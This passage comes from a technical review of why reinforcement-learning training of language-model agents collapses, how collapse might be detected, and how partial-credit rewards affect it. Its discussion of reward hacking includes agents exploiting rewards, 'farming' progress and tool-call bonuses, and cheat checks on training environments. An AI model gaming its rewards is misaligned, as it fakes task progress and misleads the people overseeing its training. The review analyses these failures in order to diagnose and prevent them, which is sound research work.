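The extra term is positive when the engine oversamples tokens with high contributions. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and they contribute +1 and −1, so the intended average is zero. If the engine samples the first token 60% of the time and the second 40%, the average becomes +0.2, although the trainer's policy is no better.

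The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Dong and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems, and measured mismatch as the standard deviation of k over all tokens in a training step. The reward stayed the same while they changed how the update weighted tokens:

| Change to the update | Effect on mismatch |
|---|---|
| TIS added | Grew more slowly |
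| Tighter limits on each token's change in probability | Grew faster |
| Limits applied to whole responses (GSPO) | No abnormal growth |
| GSPO, with unlikely tokens weighted 1.2, 2 or 3 times as much | Grew, and faster with larger weights |
| GSPO, with unlikely tokens weighted less | Grew |
| GSPO, with random weights averaging 1 | No abnormal growth |

The weighting experiments are the best evidence. Giving 20% more weight to tokens with a probability below 0.1 was enough to start the growth, and task performance fell with it. Random weights did not have this effect, so noise alone doesn't cause it, at least at the level tested. The number of tokens blocked doesn't explain the results either. The tightest token-level limits initially blocked only 0.24% of tokens, while GSPO blocked about 15% without the same growth, presumably because it drops whole responses instead of selecting tokens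 within them.

The theory is less convincing than the experiments. The gradient at each step holds the engine's probabilities fixed, so the formula shows that the update is biased but not why the bias should make the two programs' probabilities diverge further. Dong and colleagues also logged an estimate of the extra term, which grew in a run with distorted weights. That growth fits their account, but it could also be a side effect of the run failing.

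Mixture-of-experts models seem much more vulnerable. Over the same number of steps, mismatch rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in the 30-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter one. The two models were trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. According to the lay summary of the paper, which ICML accepted as a poster in 2026, a model can lose its general language abilities in severe cases. Dong and colleagues say their explanation does not cover every collapse.

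### A coding run that almost never earned its reward

A sound final reward can also be so rare that the model has very little to learn from. The book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run, which trained Qwen3-14B to repair real software bugs on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench. The agent typed commands in a sealed environment and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Training used standard GRPO on all the model's parameters, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

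Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens. The attempts became identical, so rewards within each group no longer varied, but the job kept running without an error.

A four-token failure and a long failure both earn zero, so the reward doesn't support Verma's suggestion that the model retreated to a short, safe output because it could not win. Without a KL penalty, groups in which every attempt fails produce no update, so the damage must have come from the rare groups with a success or from something else in the training setup. In a group of eight with one success, every token of that success gets an advantage of +2.65. Repeated updates of this kind could make the policy nearly deterministic, but they don't explain why the output became four tokens long.

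In a later chapter, Verma attributes more of the collapse to clipping. Clipping limited changes in a token's probability to 20% in both directions, so a token with a probability of 1% could rise to only 1.2%. A third possible cause is the learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which was 10 to 20 times higher than in Verma's 14-billion-parameter runs with modified GRPO.

The next run added a light KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which restricts the token updates most likely to reduce entropy. Entropy then stayed around 0.28. The binary reward therefore does not make collapse inevitable, though Verma acknowledges that the run changed more than one thing. After several more changes, including rewards for partial progress, the sixth run was stable until it was stopped at step 146. The model still wasn't learning, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test.

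Verma's book is a useful case report but weak evidence for a particular cause. It has a single author and summarizes the training logs instead of reproducing them. Its account of the first run gives entropy and output length but no success rates, so it is unclear how capable the agent was before the collapse.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, report a milder case with more complete results. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under standard GRPO, entropy fell almost to zero. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 32 answers to a problem was correct rose and then declined, which they call a performance collapse. But the model's average accuracy still rose from 1.6% to 16.0% over the course of training, so this is not a collapse in the sense used here.

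Zhang and colleagues also blame fixed clipping limits. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% prevented the fall in entropy, but entropy then swung widely and kept rising. Their method raises the limit for attempts with large positive advantages and for problems the model solves about half the time. With it, the model got at least one of 32 answers right on 48.2% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 34.4% under standard GRPO. All of these runs used the same reward.

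### Telling a failed update from an exploited reward

A first check is to compare the training reward with an independent measure of success. In one of Verma's search-agent runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, as expected when an agent exploits its reward. In Deng and colleagues' search agents, the training reward itself fell to zero.

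| Observation | Suggests an exploited reward | Suggests a failed update |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward during the fall | Stays high or rises | Falls with true success |
| A stricter check on the same attempts | Rejects many that earned reward | Mostly agrees with the training check |
| Final behaviour | Earns reward without doing the task | Earns no more than an ordinary failure |
| Correct attempts saved earlier in training | May become less likely as the exploit replaces them | Become less likely even while true success is rising |
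| Same reward, different update | The exploit usually returns | The collapse disappears or comes much later |

None of these is conclusive alone. The first row can mislead when there is a shaping reward, because normalization can magnify a tiny bonus until the agent can no longer earn the task reward. Total reward then falls even though the bonus caused the collapse. Logging the task and shaping rewards separately would reveal this.

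The last row has the same weakness. Mean-only normalization changes the update, not the reward, yet it fixed a collapse in Wang's agents that the prediction reward had caused. A developer also needs to run the reverse test, removing the shaping reward and keeping the update unchanged. If the agent still collapses when its only reward is a sound final check, the shaping reward can't be the cause.

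Entropy doesn't reliably show what caused a collapse. It rose before the search agents collapsed and fell in the coding run, although the agents don't seem to have exploited their rewards in either case. It also falls when a model exploits a reward for its own confidence. Large gradients are also ambiguous, because displacement, mismatch or too high a learning rate can cause them.

A developer can distinguish the kinds of update failure by testing checkpoints from before the collapse. To test for displacement, they can apply a single update and measure how the probability of known correct attempts changes. To test for mismatch, they can run the same text through the engine and the trainer and compare the probabilities, logging the largest gaps as well as the average. A large mismatch may be only a symptom, so a stronger test is to repeat the run with both programs computing identical probabilities.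 If the agent still collapses at the same point, mismatch was not the cause.

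## Whether a collapsed agent can recover, and what warns of collapse

After a collapse, a developer can keep training unchanged, remove the suspected cause and continue training the damaged model, or return to a checkpoint from before the collapse. An agent that stays at zero under unchanged training may be stuck only because the cause remains. Good results after returning to an earlier checkpoint don't show whether the damaged model could have recovered. The most direct tests of recovery come from Wang's agents with the prediction reward.

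### Training on after success reaches zero

Wang's 1.7-billion-parameter agent first scored zero at step 30 and had not recovered by step 150. Training continued unchanged, with the prediction reward and the division by the standard deviation still in place, so this run tests only whether more training is enough for recovery.

In a run with the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang lowered the shaping coefficient from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve. The success rate began to fall around step 57, when the coefficient was still 0.068, and reached zero by about step 85. It stayed at zero over the last 30 or so steps, when the coefficient was below 0.01.

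Wang's treatment of those last steps as almost pure GRPO is doubtful, because by Wang's own derivation the coefficient cancels in groups where every attempt fails. If the curve covered all 150 steps, which fits the value at step 57, the coefficient was still about 0.00001 at step 149. The division also kept magnifying the penalty for invalid actions. This run is therefore weak evidence about what happens once the cause is gone.

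A cleaner test used a second 4-billion-parameter agent, which had first scored zero at step 55. Wang resumed training from its step-125 checkpoint and switched to mean-only normalization, which prevents the collapse when used from the start of a run. The largest advantages shrank from between 5 and 9 to about 0.1, so the magnification had stopped. The agent still scored 0% in all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps, as Wang had predicted.

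After the collapses, entropy rose again to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 in the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter agents, but success did not recover. The run with the falling coefficient ended at the same entropy as the run without it. An agent can vary its wording while it repeats one action. When Wang replayed the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent, the entropy of the locations it visited was 0.09, compared with 0.91 for a healthy agent of the same size.

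### Why an agent that never succeeds has little to learn from

By this stage the agent had almost no differences in reward left to learn from. Every attempt failed, its perfect predictions no longer earned anything, and the penalty for invalid actions rarely applied. Mean-only normalization changes how the trainer scales differences in reward, but it can't create them.

Without a task gradient, the agent has to succeed by luck before it can learn to succeed again. Wang trained on 32 attempts per step, so the 50 steps after the switch contained 1,600 attempts. If the agent's true success rate was 0.1%, it would have succeeded about 1.6 times on average, with a 20% chance of no successes. The table gives the expected number of successes, with the chance of none in brackets. The last column uses 128 attempts per step, the usual budget for training on ALFWorld.

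| True success rate | 50 steps of 32 attempts | 120 steps of 32 attempts | 50 steps of 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 (almost 0%) | 38 (almost 0%) | 64 (almost 0%) |
| 0.1% | 1.6 (20%) | 3.8 (2%) | 6.4 (0.2%) |
| 0.01% | 0.16 (85%) | 0.38 (68%) | 0.64 (53%) |

One success may not be enough either, because it affects one of the eight groups in a single step. The agent would then need to succeed again before other updates erased the change.

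The evaluations would probably have missed a success rate as low as 0.1%. They covered 352 games (eleven evaluations of 32 games each), and an agent with that success rate would lose all of them 70% of the time. The results rule out a return to useful performance within 50 steps, but the agent may still have had a small chance of winning.

The agent might also recover if training went on for much longer, because the KL penalty still acts when every attempt fails, and on its own it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. That model could solve some games. Wang estimates that about 65% of groups early in the first 4-billion-parameter run contained no success, so about a third contained at least one. The rebound in entropy may reflect this pull, since the agents ended up in the same order as their reference models. If the actions eventually followed the wording back towards the reference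 model, the agent would occasionally succeed and could learn from those successes. A 50-step test is too short to show whether this would take a hundred steps or many thousands.

Wang's claim that the collapse is irreversible therefore applies only to a particular budget and a few methods. Those methods do not include returning to an earlier checkpoint, making more attempts per step, or training on examples of solved games. Each would supply the successes that the collapsed agent could not produce.

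Timing also mattered. When Wang compressed the cosine schedule so that the prediction reward disappeared during the early gains, the 4-billion-parameter agent did not collapse and averaged 40.1% over its last six evaluations. Neither the slow schedule nor the late switch in normalization brought an agent back. Wang did not test a switch to mean-only normalization during the decline, so it is unclear how late a developer could make that change.

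### Two runs that recovered by themselves

Wang's 8-billion-parameter agents that learned to predict through a separate training loss, called an auxiliary loss, behaved differently. Four runs differed only in their random seed or in the weight of that loss:

| Run | What happened | Last six evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, seed 0 | Fell to zero between steps 15 and 20 and stayed there | 0.0% |
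| Full weight, seed 42 | Scored zero from step 20 to step 30, then recovered | 72.4% |
| Full weight, seed 96 | Led the other runs with 71.9% by step 40, then fell to zero around step 85 | 0.0% |
| Half weight, seed 0 | Dipped, then recovered | 65.1% |

The seed-42 agent, which peaked at 90.6% after its recovery, may never have had a true success rate of zero. Its three failed evaluations covered 96 games. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 38% chance of losing all 96, and would still produce about three successes in the 320 training attempts between steps 20 and 30. The seed-0 agent failed 27 evaluations in a row, or 864 games. An agent with a 1% success rate would lose that many in a row only about once in 6,000 tries. A long run of zeros is therefore much stronger evidence of a lasting collapse than a single zero, and developers who stop a run at its first zero will sometimes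 discard an agent that was about to recover.

These recoveries don't contradict the result for the prediction reward, because the two kinds of run collapsed for different reasons. The auxiliary loss keeps changing the model even when every attempt fails, and those changes might have moved the agent out of its failing behaviour. The strength of the loss may matter, since the same seed got stuck at full weight but not at half weight. But there is only one half-weight run, and the outcomes at full weight varied so much that chance could explain the difference.

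### Restarting with real tests after certainty training

Jin and colleagues removed the faulty reward altogether. They took programming models that had been rewarded for their own certainty and trained them for another 40 steps with ordinary GRPO, using real tests. They started from two checkpoints, one at step 50, before most of the damage, and one at step 105. For comparison, a model trained on real tests from the beginning reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench.

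| Reward before the restart | Entropy at step 105 | Accuracy after restart from step 50 | Accuracy after restart from step 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.13 | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Probability disparity | 0.13 | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Trajectory entropy | 0.08 | 14.3% | 13.9% briefly, then 12.9% |
| Self-certainty | 0.14 | 15.1% | 12.0% |

According to the study's main text, GRPO cannot repair the late checkpoints, but the appendix results are more favourable. After training on token entropy or probability disparity, the late restart came within 0.4 percentage points of the early one, or about one problem out of 279. Accuracy was still rising when the token-entropy restart ended at 40 steps, so a longer run might have recovered more.

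The other two models did worse. The model trained on trajectory entropy gained accuracy for a while and then declined. For the model trained on self-certainty, the late restart ended three points below the early one, and a restart from step 80 ended only slightly above the late one, at 12.5%. Much of the lasting damage in that run therefore happened between steps 50 and 80.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GRPO fails when the model's output has become too uniform, because attempts that look alike give it nothing to compare. The trajectory-entropy model fits this explanation, since it had the lowest entropy at the restart. The self-certainty model doesn't fit, because it had the worst result even though its entropy was slightly higher than that of the two models that recovered. Entropy at the restart is evidently not enough to predict whether a model can recover.

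The comparison with Wang's agents is limited because these models had lost much less. After the longest runs with each of the four certainty rewards, the models still solved between 9.3% and 13.9% of the problems. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 82% of the time. The real tests could therefore provide a task gradient from the first step. This supports the view that recovery depends on the agent still succeeding sometimes, though the self-certainty result shows that occasional success does not guarantee full recovery within 40 steps.

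The same experiment gives some evidence for going back to an earlier checkpoint. Restarting the self-certainty model from step 50 instead of step 105 raised its final accuracy from 12.0% to 15.1%. The developer would lose 55 steps of training, but those steps had only made the model worse.

### Rolling back and encouraging exploration

Returning to an earlier checkpoint restores the agent's earlier ability because the parameters are the same. If the reward and the update are unchanged, the agent will probably decline again, perhaps at a different time. Wang's two 4-billion-parameter agents reached zero at steps 85 and 55 despite having the same settings.

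*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined a rollback with changes to training. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 turns of tool use. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 1, and small bonuses and penalties discouraged habits such as repeated searches. Training used mean-only normalization and 512 attempts per step.

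Late in training, entropy dropped sharply and the agent stopped improving. Tai and colleagues define an automatic trigger for this situation. Let H̄(u) be the average entropy over the last w updates before step u, and ā(u) the average grade, without the bonuses and penalties. The trigger requires both

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H

|ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

for several checks in a row. Entropy must have fallen by at least δ_H while the grade changed by no more than δ_a. Falling entropy with a rising grade does not set it off, because an agent that is learning should become more certain. Tai and colleagues do not give the values of w, δ_H, δ_a or the number of checks, so other developers can't reproduce the trigger exactly or judge how often it would raise a false alarm.

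When the trigger fired, the trainer returned to the checkpoint at step 20. It restored both the model and the optimizer's state, raised the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005, and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Entropy eventually recovered, the KL divergence grew more slowly than in the original run, and the agent scored higher on BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images, reaching 42.3% at step 25.

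This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show recovery from total collapse. The original run had stopped improving, and training resumed from an earlier model that still worked well. Tai and colleagues also changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, and report no run that rolled back without these changes. A second attempt from step 20 might have done better by chance alone.

The turn limit also makes the size of the gain uncertain. The final agent scored 42.3% with a limit of 75 turns and 35.7% with a limit of 50. If the original run was tested with a limit below 75, part of its apparent disadvantage would come from the lower limit.

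Rolling back was still a sensible use of compute, because generating the attempts for one step took about 25 minutes on average after step 5, and over 36 minutes at the slowest. Five more steps on a stalled agent would have taken about two hours, not counting the parameter updates. A developer can roll back only if the trainer saved a healthy checkpoint, so frequent saving matters most in long and expensive runs.

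### Gradient spikes as a point of no return

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues claim that recovery becomes unlikely once the gradient norm spikes. Their training curves show that agents did not improve again after a spike when training continued unchanged. The curves do not show whether agents would recover if a developer lowered the learning rate or removed the cause.

The curves leave little time for an agent to recover, even if training continues unchanged. The runs lasted between 100 and 200 steps, and the spike on Bandit came at step 170, so at most 30 steps remained. A proper test would save a checkpoint just after the spike and resume training from it several times, with and without a change to the update.

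The spikes also come too late to be a useful warning, since none came before the average reward had peaked or collapsed.

### A warning rule with three conditions

Wang looked for a pattern that appears before success reaches zero, and settled on a rule that raises an alarm when all of the following have occurred:

- entropy has fallen
- the agent's predictions are at least 95% accurate
- the average episode lasts at least 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 of 50 steps on ALFWorld

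Together, the three conditions describe an agent that has become more certain, predicts nearly everything that happens, and does not finish its tasks. The conditions tend to appear one after another, so the rule covers the whole history of the run instead of requiring all three at once.

Wang chose the thresholds from four collapsed runs, fixed them, and then applied the rule once to 14 other runs. Three of these had collapsed, and the rule raised an alarm in all three:

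| Collapsed run | Warning before the collapse |
|---|---|
| Groups of 8 attempts | 73 steps |
| Shaping coefficient of 0.01 | 53 steps |
| Groups of 16 attempts | 13 steps |

Three out of three is a small sample. A rule that caught only half of such collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. Five more reward-driven collapses, including both on WebShop, finished after the test, and Wang never scored the rule on them.

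The warnings may also be less useful than the table suggests. Wang measured their lead times back from the first evaluation in a lasting spell at or below 6.5% success (at most two wins in 32 games), when the agent has already lost most of its ability. In the main runs with the three model sizes, success started to fall 10 to 40 steps before the first zero. A warning 13 steps ahead could therefore come after the decline has begun, when changing the normalization might no longer help. It would still leave time to stop the run and save compute, or to return to an earlier checkpoint.

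The rule raised one alarm among the 11 runs that did not collapse, on the agent that Wang rewarded for its stated confidence. Wang counts this as at most one false alarm, because the agent did somewhat worse than ordinary agents on the 140-game test and the rule may have detected a real weakness, but the alarm was still wrong as a prediction of collapse.

This test was also easier than the count of eleven healthy runs suggests. Three runs had no prediction reward, and their agents apparently wrote no predictions, so they could not have met the accuracy condition. The agents in two more learned to write shuffled or random text in place of predictions, which makes 95% accuracy unlikely. Wang had concluded partly from another two that entropy alone was not enough, so those were not independent tests. The one false alarm was among the remaining four runs. For agents that make accurate predictions,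 the rule's false-alarm rate is therefore likely to be higher than one in eleven.

### Low entropy in successful agents

Wang added the other two conditions because falling entropy often accompanies successful training. Three healthy 4-billion-parameter runs would have set off an alarm based on low entropy:

| Run | Lowest entropy reported | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction reward with mean-only normalization | 0.095 | The agent was winning more games |
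| Prediction reward normalized separately | 0.094 | Prediction accuracy was falling, and the agent did not collapse |
| Auxiliary loss | 0.04 | Success was about to rise from 28% to 59% |

The third run improved most between steps 65 and 72, shortly after its entropy reached its lowest point. A developer who stopped the run at that point would have missed this improvement.

Entropy can also make a collapsed agent look healthy, because it rebounds after a collapse. The collapsed 4-billion-parameter agent had an entropy of 0.44, more than ten times the lowest value in the successful auxiliary-loss run. The warning sign is the earlier fall in entropy, and even that has to be interpreted alongside what the agent achieves.

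Tai and colleagues deal with the same problem by pairing entropy with the outcome grade. However, their trigger requires the grade to stay almost level, so it may not fire while success is dropping quickly. Once success has settled at zero the grade is level again, but entropy may by then be rising, as it did in Wang's agents. The trigger could still fire at the peak, before the decline starts. Requiring only that the grade not improve would cover both a plateau and a fall.

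### Collapses that the rule misses

Wang's rule detects collapse only when the agent repeats a predictable action until it runs out of steps. The 8-billion-parameter agents with the auxiliary loss failed differently. In the run with seed 0, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, and the agent's text at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36. The episodes did not reach their maximum length, so the rule could not detect the failure. Monitoring response length would have shown the change.

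It would also miss several other collapses. Deng and colleagues' search agents became more random before they failed, which is the opposite of the change the entropy condition requires. The coding agent that Verma describes ended up producing outputs of about four tokens, and Yu's mathematics models also shortened their answers. None of these systems made predictions that a program could score, and agents usually don't. The mutual-information measure is better suited to detecting the generic reasoning found in Sokoban, although it tracks the reasoning and not the agent's ability.

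A developer could adapt the rule by replacing prediction accuracy with whatever the shaping reward measures. The warning sign would be a shaping score near its maximum while the agent still fails to finish its tasks. The slide agent showed this pattern, as its review calls always succeeded but it used all 35 turns without making a deck. Nobody has tested this broader rule on new runs, and it would not help with collapses caused by the update alone.

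The share of groups in which every attempt fails is a more general signal, because it measures how much the agent can still learn from the task. With eight groups per step, six contain a success when the share is 25%, about three when it is 65%, and fewer than one on average when it is 90%. In Wang's run with groups of 8 attempts, the share was already between 50% and 60% before it began to climb.

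The trend in the share is more informative than its level, since a hard task produces many failed groups even in a healthy run. Waiting for the share to reach 100% would give almost no warning. In the run with groups of 16, it did so at about step 75, and the agent scored its first zero at step 80.

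## Training with partial credit without collapse

Several agents trained with partial credit improved and kept their gains. Their developers added partial credit because an agent trained on an outcome reward learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Wang's prediction reward dominated the update in these same groups. Whether partial credit helps there depends on what the agent must do to earn it and how the training method scales it.

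### Progress graded on the agent's files

*Tev* trains agents on long computer tasks, such as building a clean sales database from six months of messy files. A program first creates the correct data, then damages the files according to a recorded plan, so every intermediate result has a known correct version. After each turn, a grader compares the agent's files with these correct versions and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1.

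Each part of a task has a weight and a list of earlier parts it depends on. Its credit cannot exceed the lowest score among those earlier parts. Suppose three consecutive parts have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the agent's work on them scores 1, 0.4 and 0.9. The last part then counts as 0.4:

Φ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.52

Without the cap, Φ would be 0.77. With it, an agent gains little from a neat summary of incorrect tables. Repeating a finished step earns nothing, and overwriting a correct table lowers the score. The developers also tried 14 ways of cheating in each environment, including submitting empty output and copying the input, and kept the environment only if all 14 scored zero.

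The total reward for an attempt is

R = 1 if it passes the final check, plus λΦ at the end

where λ is 0.25. A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25.

Strict potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero, so rewards would again be identical within a group that had no success. *Tev* therefore keeps the final potential, even though this changes the goal of training.

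### How far progress credit can distort the goal

*Tev* derives a limit on that change. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability p₁ and another with a higher probability p₂. Let Φ̄₁ and Φ̄₂ be the average progress of their failed attempts. The average reward of policy k is

pₖ(1 + λ) + (1 − pₖ)λΦ̄ₖ

The case most favourable to the less successful policy is that its failures are almost complete (Φ̄₁ = 1), while the other policy's failures achieve nothing (Φ̄₂ = 0). It then earns more if

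p₁(1 + λ) + (1 − p₁)λ > p₂(1 + λ)

which rearranges to

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is largest when p₁ is zero. With λ = 0.25, this maximum is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20. The shaped reward can therefore favour the less successful policy only if the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. For example, a policy that always almost finishes earns 0.25, while one that succeeds 19% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing earns 0.2375. If the second policy succeeded 21% of the time, it would earn 0.2625, more than the first.

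Twenty points is a large allowance when success is rare. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of *Tev*'s training environments, so it could lose all of those successes during training in return for better failures and still stay within the limit. Even in less extreme cases, the reward can favor a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time with an average progress of 0.6 on its failures earns 0.205, while one that succeeds 10% of the time but averages 0.3 on its failures earns 0.193.

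The limit also applies only to which policy earns more on average. It does not restrict how strongly one update pushes the policy. Take four failed attempts with progress scores of 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.78, which are among the levels where attempts at the database task ended:

| Weight λ | Limit on lost success | Advantages with division by the spread | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
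| 0.25 | 20 points | −1.31, −0.61, +0.81, +1.11 | −0.099, −0.046, +0.061, +0.084 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 points | −1.31, −0.61, +0.81, +1.11 | −0.0004, −0.0002, +0.0002, +0.0003 |

Reducing λ brings the goal closer to plain success, but with the division it leaves the update in this group unchanged.

Such a limit can give little protection. Wang's agents lost almost all their ability even though the total prediction rewards of two policies could differ by at most 0.2, which is equivalent to 2 percentage points of success when a success earns 10. By this measure, the reward was ten times safer than *Tev*'s.

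*Tev*'s training may not test its claim that exact progress scores are safe to magnify. The main formula divides by the spread, which can magnify small differences, but the appendix describes advantages that subtract only the average of the other attempts at the same turn. If the software followed the appendix, it never magnified small differences, and *Tev*'s success is also what one would expect from subtracting the average alone.

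### What the progress score added

*Tev* compares several rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 264 of the easier environments. The test was 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, with five attempts at each:

| Reward during training | Average graded score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
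| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome plus change in progress | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| The same, normalized over whole attempts | 0.28 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome plus the full progress score at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

The gain in complete solutions is tiny. With 18 tasks, 6% is one task and 11% is two. The difference between 6% and 7% of attempts is about one success in 90 attempts. Each result also comes from a single training run. The graded score, which gives credit for partly correct work, improved more clearly.

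The outcome-only model failed to improve but did not collapse. It used 16.7 GPU-hours per training step, compared with 9.0 for the main method. The trainer threw away groups with equal rewards and generated replacements, which probably explains the extra GPU time.

The last row of the table shows a mild case of farming. If an agent's files stay at a progress score of 0.7 for ten more turns, the agent receives ten more rewards when the reward is based on the full score, but none when it is based on the change in score. Under the full-score reward, attempts became longer, and more of them reached the text limit before the agent submitted its work.

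Training a 27-billion-parameter model on all 1,170 environments raised the share of attempts it fully solved from 12% to 16% on the same tasks. On 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the share rose from 4% to 10%. *Tev* reports no benchmark scores for an outcome-only model of this size, so the gain could come from the new environments, the progress score or both.

### Credit for each check passed

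Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, obtained a much larger improvement with a simpler reward. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, of which it uses 10 billion for each token, to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. If an attempt passed P of a task's checks, it earned

R = P / 20

Passing ten of twenty checks therefore earns 0.5, while passing two of four earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues based the reward on the number of checks passed rather than the fraction because they had designed harder tasks to have more checks, each requiring roughly the same amount of work.

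This reward has no bonus for finishing. On the median task, which has four checks, an agent that always passes three earns 0.15, while one that passes all four 70% of the time and none otherwise earns 0.14. The reward can favour an agent that never completes the task over one that usually does. *Tev*'s limit of 20 points would prevent this.

The training method protected against collapse in a way the reward did not. Yang and colleagues used PPO with a critic as large as the agent, and each batch contained one attempt at each of 512 tasks. With only one attempt per task, they could not divide rewards by the spread within a group of attempts. They did not rescale the rewards in any other way, so a difference of one check remained a difference of 0.05 in reward.

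That makes the critic's accuracy more important. Its *explained variance* is the share of the variation in rewards that it accounts for, and a negative value means subtracting its estimates adds noise. A critic without prior training started at −33.6 and was below zero in 30 of 58 logged steps. The explained variance of the main run's critic, which had first trained on an earlier set of tasks, never went negative.

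The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the average partial-credit score on a benchmark of longer tasks:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 18.9 |
| Original model, then pass-or-fail reward | 47.2% | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuned on successful examples | 49.4% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuned, then credit per check on unfiltered tasks | 59.9% | 25.4 |
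| Fine-tuned, then credit per check on filtered tasks | 64.0% | 27.9 |

Training with credit for each check raised the fine-tuned model's score by 14.6 points, while training with a pass-or-fail reward raised the original model's by 3.4. The two runs also differed in their starting model, their tasks, and whether the trainer reused the expert choices made during generation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The 64.0% score is probably slightly too high because it comes from the best of the checkpoints, which they tested on this benchmark every ten steps.

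They also tried GRPO with the same tasks and credit per check. The agent solved 51.7% of the benchmark at both step 10 and step 20, while the PPO agent had reached 56.2% at step 10. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. That explanation fits a pass-or-fail reward better, because with partial credit, failed attempts that pass different numbers of checks still provide a signal. The GRPO agent did not collapse either, but 20 steps is a short test, since Wang's two larger models took 65 and 85 steps to reach zero in the main runs.

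Extra turns earn nothing by themselves under this reward, but they give the agent more chances to pass another check. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. In the main run, it doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. The finished agent still averaged 94 turns per task on the benchmark, up from 32 before reinforcement learning.

The training reward was also a poor guide to further improvement. It stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the last 60 steps, while success on the benchmark rose from about 57% to 64%. A developer who watched only the average number of checks passed might have stopped the run too early.

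### A flat bonus for successful tool calls

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a reward in *SpeechGym* that looks much more dangerous. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to handle customer-service calls by voice, looking up and changing records in a database as it talked. Each successful tool call earned 0.1, each failed one lost 0.1, and resolving the customer's problem earned 1.

This closely resembles the slide agent's bonus for successful calls but is ten times as large. An episode can last 50 steps, so an agent that spent every step on a successful lookup would receive 5.0 before discounting, five times the reward for solving the problem. Training also divided advantages by the spread of rewards in each group, used only four attempts per task and had no KL penalty.

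Fan and colleagues added the bonus because the outcome alone gave almost no signal, with rewards differing within only 16% of groups, compared with 99.6% with the bonus. In their example, four failed conversations earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 from tool calls. After normalization, their advantages are about +1.18, −1.52, +0.51 and −0.17. The first conversation is reinforced most, even if its three successful calls were the same lookup repeated.

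Yet the trained agent improved greatly. On τ-Voice, a benchmark with different simulated callers, voices and scoring software, its success rate rose from 24% to 53%:

| Measure on τ-Voice | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks solved | 24% | 62% |
| Retail tasks solved | 45% | 73% |
| Telecom tasks solved | 4% | 24% |
| Tasks with an unauthorized or wrong change to a record | 23% | 10% |
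| Tasks in which the agent got stuck in a loop | 14% | 5% |
| Average turns | 26 | 24 |
| Average tokens per task | 51,195 | 48,398 |

The benchmark draws on the same set of tasks as the training environment, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those tasks. Even so, the callers' words and the agent's lookups differ between conversations.

The agent clearly did not abandon its task to farm the bonus, since success more than doubled. It could still have made some unnecessary tool calls to collect the bonus, and Fan and colleagues do not report the number of calls. The fall in turns does not rule this out, because the agent can make several calls in one turn. The fall in tokens is better evidence against farming, since every call and its result add text, but a few redundant lookups per conversation could have gone unnoticed. The drop in loops is weak evidence, because a looping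 agent is stuck, often repeating a call that fails and so lowers its reward.

The bonus may have worked because a successful tool call often meant that the agent had understood the caller. Before training, the agent got a name, number or other detail wrong in 32% of spoken conversations, compared with 2% of the same tasks in text. A lookup fails if the agent mishears the account number, so rewarding successful lookups also rewards careful listening, at least until the agent learns to repeat an easy lookup.

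Fan and colleagues give no task scores for an agent trained on the outcome alone, so their results do not show that the bonus caused the improvement. They also test only one finished checkpoint, which does not show that further training would be safe, since the slide agent was working well at step 200 but was useless at step 300.

### Whether the agent can reach the rewarded progress

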